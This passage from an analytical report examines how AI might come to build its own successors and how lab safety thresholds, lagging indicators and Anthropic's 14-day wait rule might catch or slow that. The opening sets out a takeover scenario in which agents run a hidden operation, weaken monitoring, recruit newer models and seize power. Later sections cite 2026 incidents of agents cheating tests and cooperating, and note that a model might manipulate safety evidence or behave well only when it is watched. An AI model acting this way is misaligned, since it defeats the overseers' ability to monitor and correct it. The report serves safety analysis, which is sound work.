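1. Agents set up a hidden operation on the company's computers and keep it running.
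2. They weaken the security and monitoring that might expose it.
3. People go on training more capable models, and the hidden group recruits them.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work to these models, until the group controls the company and the development of future AI systems.
5. Governments and armed forces may by then depend on those systems, so the group can seize power.

In this account, the danger begins while people are still building every successor, so the agents don't at first need to design a better mind themselves. But the worst outcome comes only after AI systems have taken control of designing new ones. In Soares's sharp left turn, by contrast, general ability alone makes a single system dangerous enough to cause such an outcome. The incidents of 2026 can't show which account is right, because they involved agents that had learned to cheat and cooperate, and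 both accounts allow for that.

Cotra's 50% is an impression, not a measurement on any scale. She was comparing the July incident with the cheating known six months earlier, mostly single agents editing a test or finding an answer file. Readers asked her how the agents could take over, and one asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on isolated machines. That might well have prevented this incident, but a company that wants agents to do its research can't keep all of them isolated. At the end of August, she expected the best agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, so her forecast runs until early 2027.

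She also doubts there will be another warning as clear. The July agents were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people. Later ones might hide better, and companies might play down what they find. Fewer reported incidents in 2027 could therefore mean that agents were behaving better or just that they were harder to catch.

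## Do the thresholds that developers watch fit any of the orderings?

Several AI companies have safety policies that set out in advance thresholds, which are levels of ability or rates of progress that call for stronger precautions. Some of these thresholds concern AI research itself. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was unsure whether it had met its own threshold, and then told investors that it had.

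### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, sets a threshold for automated research in any field where sudden progress could upset the balance of power, such as energy or weapons. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because AI is probably strongest there. It adds that faster AI research could by itself bring on all the other dangers in the policy very quickly, which is also the reason to watch AI research first under the research-first ordering.

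Anthropic's threshold can be met through either a replacement test or an acceleration test. Its models pass the replacement test if they could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The acceleration test is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much AI help. This pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

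Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have helped in 2024. The rating becomes Critical if the model is a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI makes a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has one level for models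 that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, and another for models that have made AI progress substantially faster. Either company may have changed its wording since.

| Threshold | What would meet it | Step of successor-building |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A good engineering assistant for every researcher | 1 and 2 |
| OpenAI, Critical, by ability | A superhuman research scientist | 4, and perhaps 5 |
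| OpenAI, Critical, by speed | A generation's progress in a fifth of the time | No particular step |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The whole work of any team that improves AI | 4, at least within one team's field |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Substantially faster AI progress, for example twice as fast | No particular step |
| Anthropic, replacement test | The work of the whole research staff | 4, and nearly 5 |
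| Anthropic, acceleration test | Twice the pace, plausibly because of AI | No particular step |

The speed thresholds match no particular step because a company could meet them while people still made all the main research decisions. METR found something close to this at Anthropic, where the pace had roughly doubled while AI mainly assisted people. Anthropic's replacement test is much closer to testing whether AI can build its successor unaided. But executives are not research scientists, so a company could in principle replace its entire research staff while its executives still decided what to build.

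These thresholds all concern AI research, whether or not the model can do anything else, so they suit the research-first ordering best. If broad competence came first, capable systems could work in offices and hospitals for years without meeting any of them. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for general competence itself, but it covers part of that period with thresholds for particular dangers, such as substantial help with biological weapons. Another threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, have access to sensitive assets, and could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. It requires only a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors. Cotra's takeover story also begins there.

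The thresholds would work worst if redesign came first. A seed AI only has to be good at improving itself, which is much less than a whole research staff does. If it could rewrite itself in an afternoon, it might go through many versions before anyone had enough benchmark scores to see a trend. Bostrom's version would be easier to catch, because his seed AI becomes better than its programmers at AI design before it acquires its other skills. A developer running the replacement test might notice that. But a small, secret project would probably have no policy requiring the test and no outside reviewers.

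In March 2025, Anthropic separated its research thresholds into two levels. The lower one, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, roughly matches step 3, research that people specify. The current policy has no separate level for this ability, though Anthropic writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

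Anthropic's August risk report covered the period up to 15 July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the report said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR read the unredacted version and calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate if the factor had been 1.2.

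METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers closest to the question, at both organisations, thought it probably had not. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress well enough to tell 1.97 from 2, as the wide range around METR's later estimate shows. The answer also depended on how much of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the speedup in 2025, but believed that its models had become a key reason the faster trend was continuing.

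METR had criticized Anthropic's reasoning about automated research before. In February, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR responded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

The next statements came in a prospectus, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* dates the first public version to 26 October and the first amendment to 2 November. Zinner compared the wording of successive versions:

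- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it in the past. The amended prospectus also said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, in a second amendment, it said that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

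METR published its assessment of Anthropic's pace between the two amendments. Going by that assessment and the text of Anthropic's policy, Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the acceleration threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz). Her view doesn't contradict METR's doubts about July, because the assessment included models that finished training as late as October.

The day before the second amendment, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing the research staff. This is compatible with the prospectus because the card concerns one model, while the determination in the prospectus rests on models that Anthropic expects to build.

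Two days after the second amendment to Anthropic's IPO filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish had promised on 5 November that the company would report within weeks on where it stood against its policy. Until then, anyone who wanted to know whether Anthropic had met its research threshold had to read the long IPO filing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the price range in the same filing valued the company at up to about $1.02 trillion.

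Investors may welcome such news as well as fear it. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that computing power spent on its own use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development". Anthropic also warned that using AI to build the next generation of AI could pose a considerable safety risk. Anthropic has a commercial reason to claim acceleration and a legal reason not to conceal it, so the determination is weaker evidence of speed than METR's figures.

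### Why the warning tends to come late

Benchmark scores are a lagging indicator because they show a change only after researchers have had the ideas behind it, used them to train a model, and tested that model. One model's high score is also not enough to establish a change, because it may be luck or the result of an unusually large training run.

Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, and each model uses only research done more than three months before its completion. On 1 January, AI doubles the pace of research. The April model shows no gain from this, because all its research predates the change. The July model reflects the first three months of faster work, and the October model the next three. If the company waits for two unusually large gains before it believes in a trend, it recognises the doubling in October. By then it has done in nine months what would have taken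 eighteen at the old pace, and it has approved plans for later models without knowing how fast research was moving.

In the real case, METR measured the faster pace from October 2025, and Anthropic announced its determination thirteen months later. That gap overstates the delay, because METR thinks causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025, while the policy concerns a doubling that AI substantially explains. But Anthropic admitted that it had recognised an earlier acceleration only afterwards, so the problem was more than theoretical.

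A leading indicator would change before the better models exist. For its Critical level, OpenAI uses an agent that is a superhuman research scientist as the leading indicator and fivefold progress as the lagging one. But a developer doesn't need to wait for a system that strong. It could randomly assign researchers either the newest model or an older one and compare how quickly they finish similar projects. It could also count how many of the ideas that improved its training methods came from AI. Both measures could rise months before the next generation of models is ready to test.

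Some of the information that companies already collect is early but hard to interpret. Rai reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, and first exceeded monthly staff costs, excluding shares, in April. This measure is early because use rises before the models it helps to build are finished. But Anthropic's research obviously didn't go 250 times as fast, and the figure includes Claude's work for the sales and operations teams. Treating such a figure as an alarm would produce many false alarms. The August report shows the opposite risk, since Anthropic's leading indicators then gave a factor below 2 and did not settle the question.

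Anthropic's policy allows for the delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This let Anthropic report the threshold as met before any model had clearly met it. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic redacted forecasts from METR's assessment, and Zinner notes that Anthropic doesn't say in the prospectus which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

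The threshold may have worked as an early warning of AI models building their successors without people. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that models could not yet do this but might be able to "in the near future". The threshold worked less well as a warning of acceleration, because the faster pace was already affecting the company's decisions while its staff were still discussing whether the speedup was above or below a factor of 2.

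### What meeting the threshold requires

Until February 2026, crossing a threshold could have stopped development at Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes the old policy's commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped the commitment, arguing that if one developer paused, the least careful ones might set the pace.

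The current policy instead contains plans and recommendations. Anthropic plans to record all critical activity in its AI development, use AI to search those records for threats from people or models, and systematically test its models' alignment. It also recommends a higher standard for the whole industry. That standard includes a strong argument that nobody, not even a company's chief executive or a team backed by a powerful state, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to that standard alone.

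Two firmer commitments depend on what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the research threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Read literally, the November determination might not trigger this requirement, because Anthropic says it has met the threshold but hasn't said that any existing model crosses it. The second commitment also applies to a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop". If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic must delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Such evidence would be hard to find, because several companies are releasing strong models within weeks of each other.

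### A wait between generations

Amodei announced further measures on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days and wants American law to require that of every leading developer. Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model until January instead of beginning in November, a delay of six weeks or more. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

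How much a wait slows development depends on how long a generation takes. The table gives the largest possible effect, assuming no work on the next model happens during the wait. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

| Time to make a generation | Generations a year, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
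| Three months | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Two weeks | 26 | 13 | 3.5 |

A 14-day wait makes little difference at today's pace, but it would matter much more if AI shortened the work of a generation to a few weeks. Amodei's stated purpose is to stop the process from "accelerating out of control". Like a training run of fixed length, a fixed wait rules out runaway growth in any loop that runs through new frontier models. Even if research were instant, a 14-day wait would allow only about 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait about four, though each generation could still be much better than the last.

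This rule suits the research-first ordering, in which the danger comes from each model speeding up work on the next. Under the competence-first ordering, the 14-day wait would give testers some time with a broadly able model before it was used for research, but it would do nothing about harm the model could cause in other work. Two weeks of testing also would not reveal a model that behaved well because it detected that it was being watched. If redesign came first, the rule's effect would depend on whether each rewritten version counted as a new frontier model. Waiting 14 days after every rewrite would nearly halt a seed AI's progress, but the rule would never apply to it if only newly trained models counted.

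The rule also exempts work on alignment, security and safety. There is a good case for this, because the newest model may be the best at finding faults in itself and in the company's defences. But Anthropic warns in its own policy that AI systems may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and may be able to manipulate the evidence, once AI research is automated. A model that wanted to influence its successors could also do so through safety research, which the exemption lets it start on the first day.

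Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the measures are mostly publicity. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the new one, and the company itself decides which work counts as safety. Anthropic had also told investors on 26 October that it had put off a pretraining run for more than a month, so the delay was not new. The article accepts that the delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 came out on schedule, ten days before the shares began trading.

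A legally required wait would answer part of this criticism by applying to competitors and giving someone the power to check. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In his commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz supports independent audits but doubts they would work against a company determined to get around them. He is also unconvinced by Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely, because Amodei doesn't explain how the company would know.

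The October prospectus had a different emphasis, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He reads the company as saying that it would lose to its rivals unless it closed the loop in which Claude helps build Claude. In his reading, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it would slow down only along with the rest of the industry. A 14-day wait goes slightly further than that, at a small commercial cost. A 60-to-90-day wait would cost a company far more if its competitors did not have to wait too.

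Outsiders with the right records could check whether a company waited before using a new model in capabilities research. Anthropic plans to keep logs of its AI development that should show which model worked on which task and when, so an evaluator inside the company could look for any such use in a model's first two weeks. The evaluator would need nearly as much access as an employee, which Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators in September. According to Mowshowitz, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them all of that access, partly to protect trade secrets.
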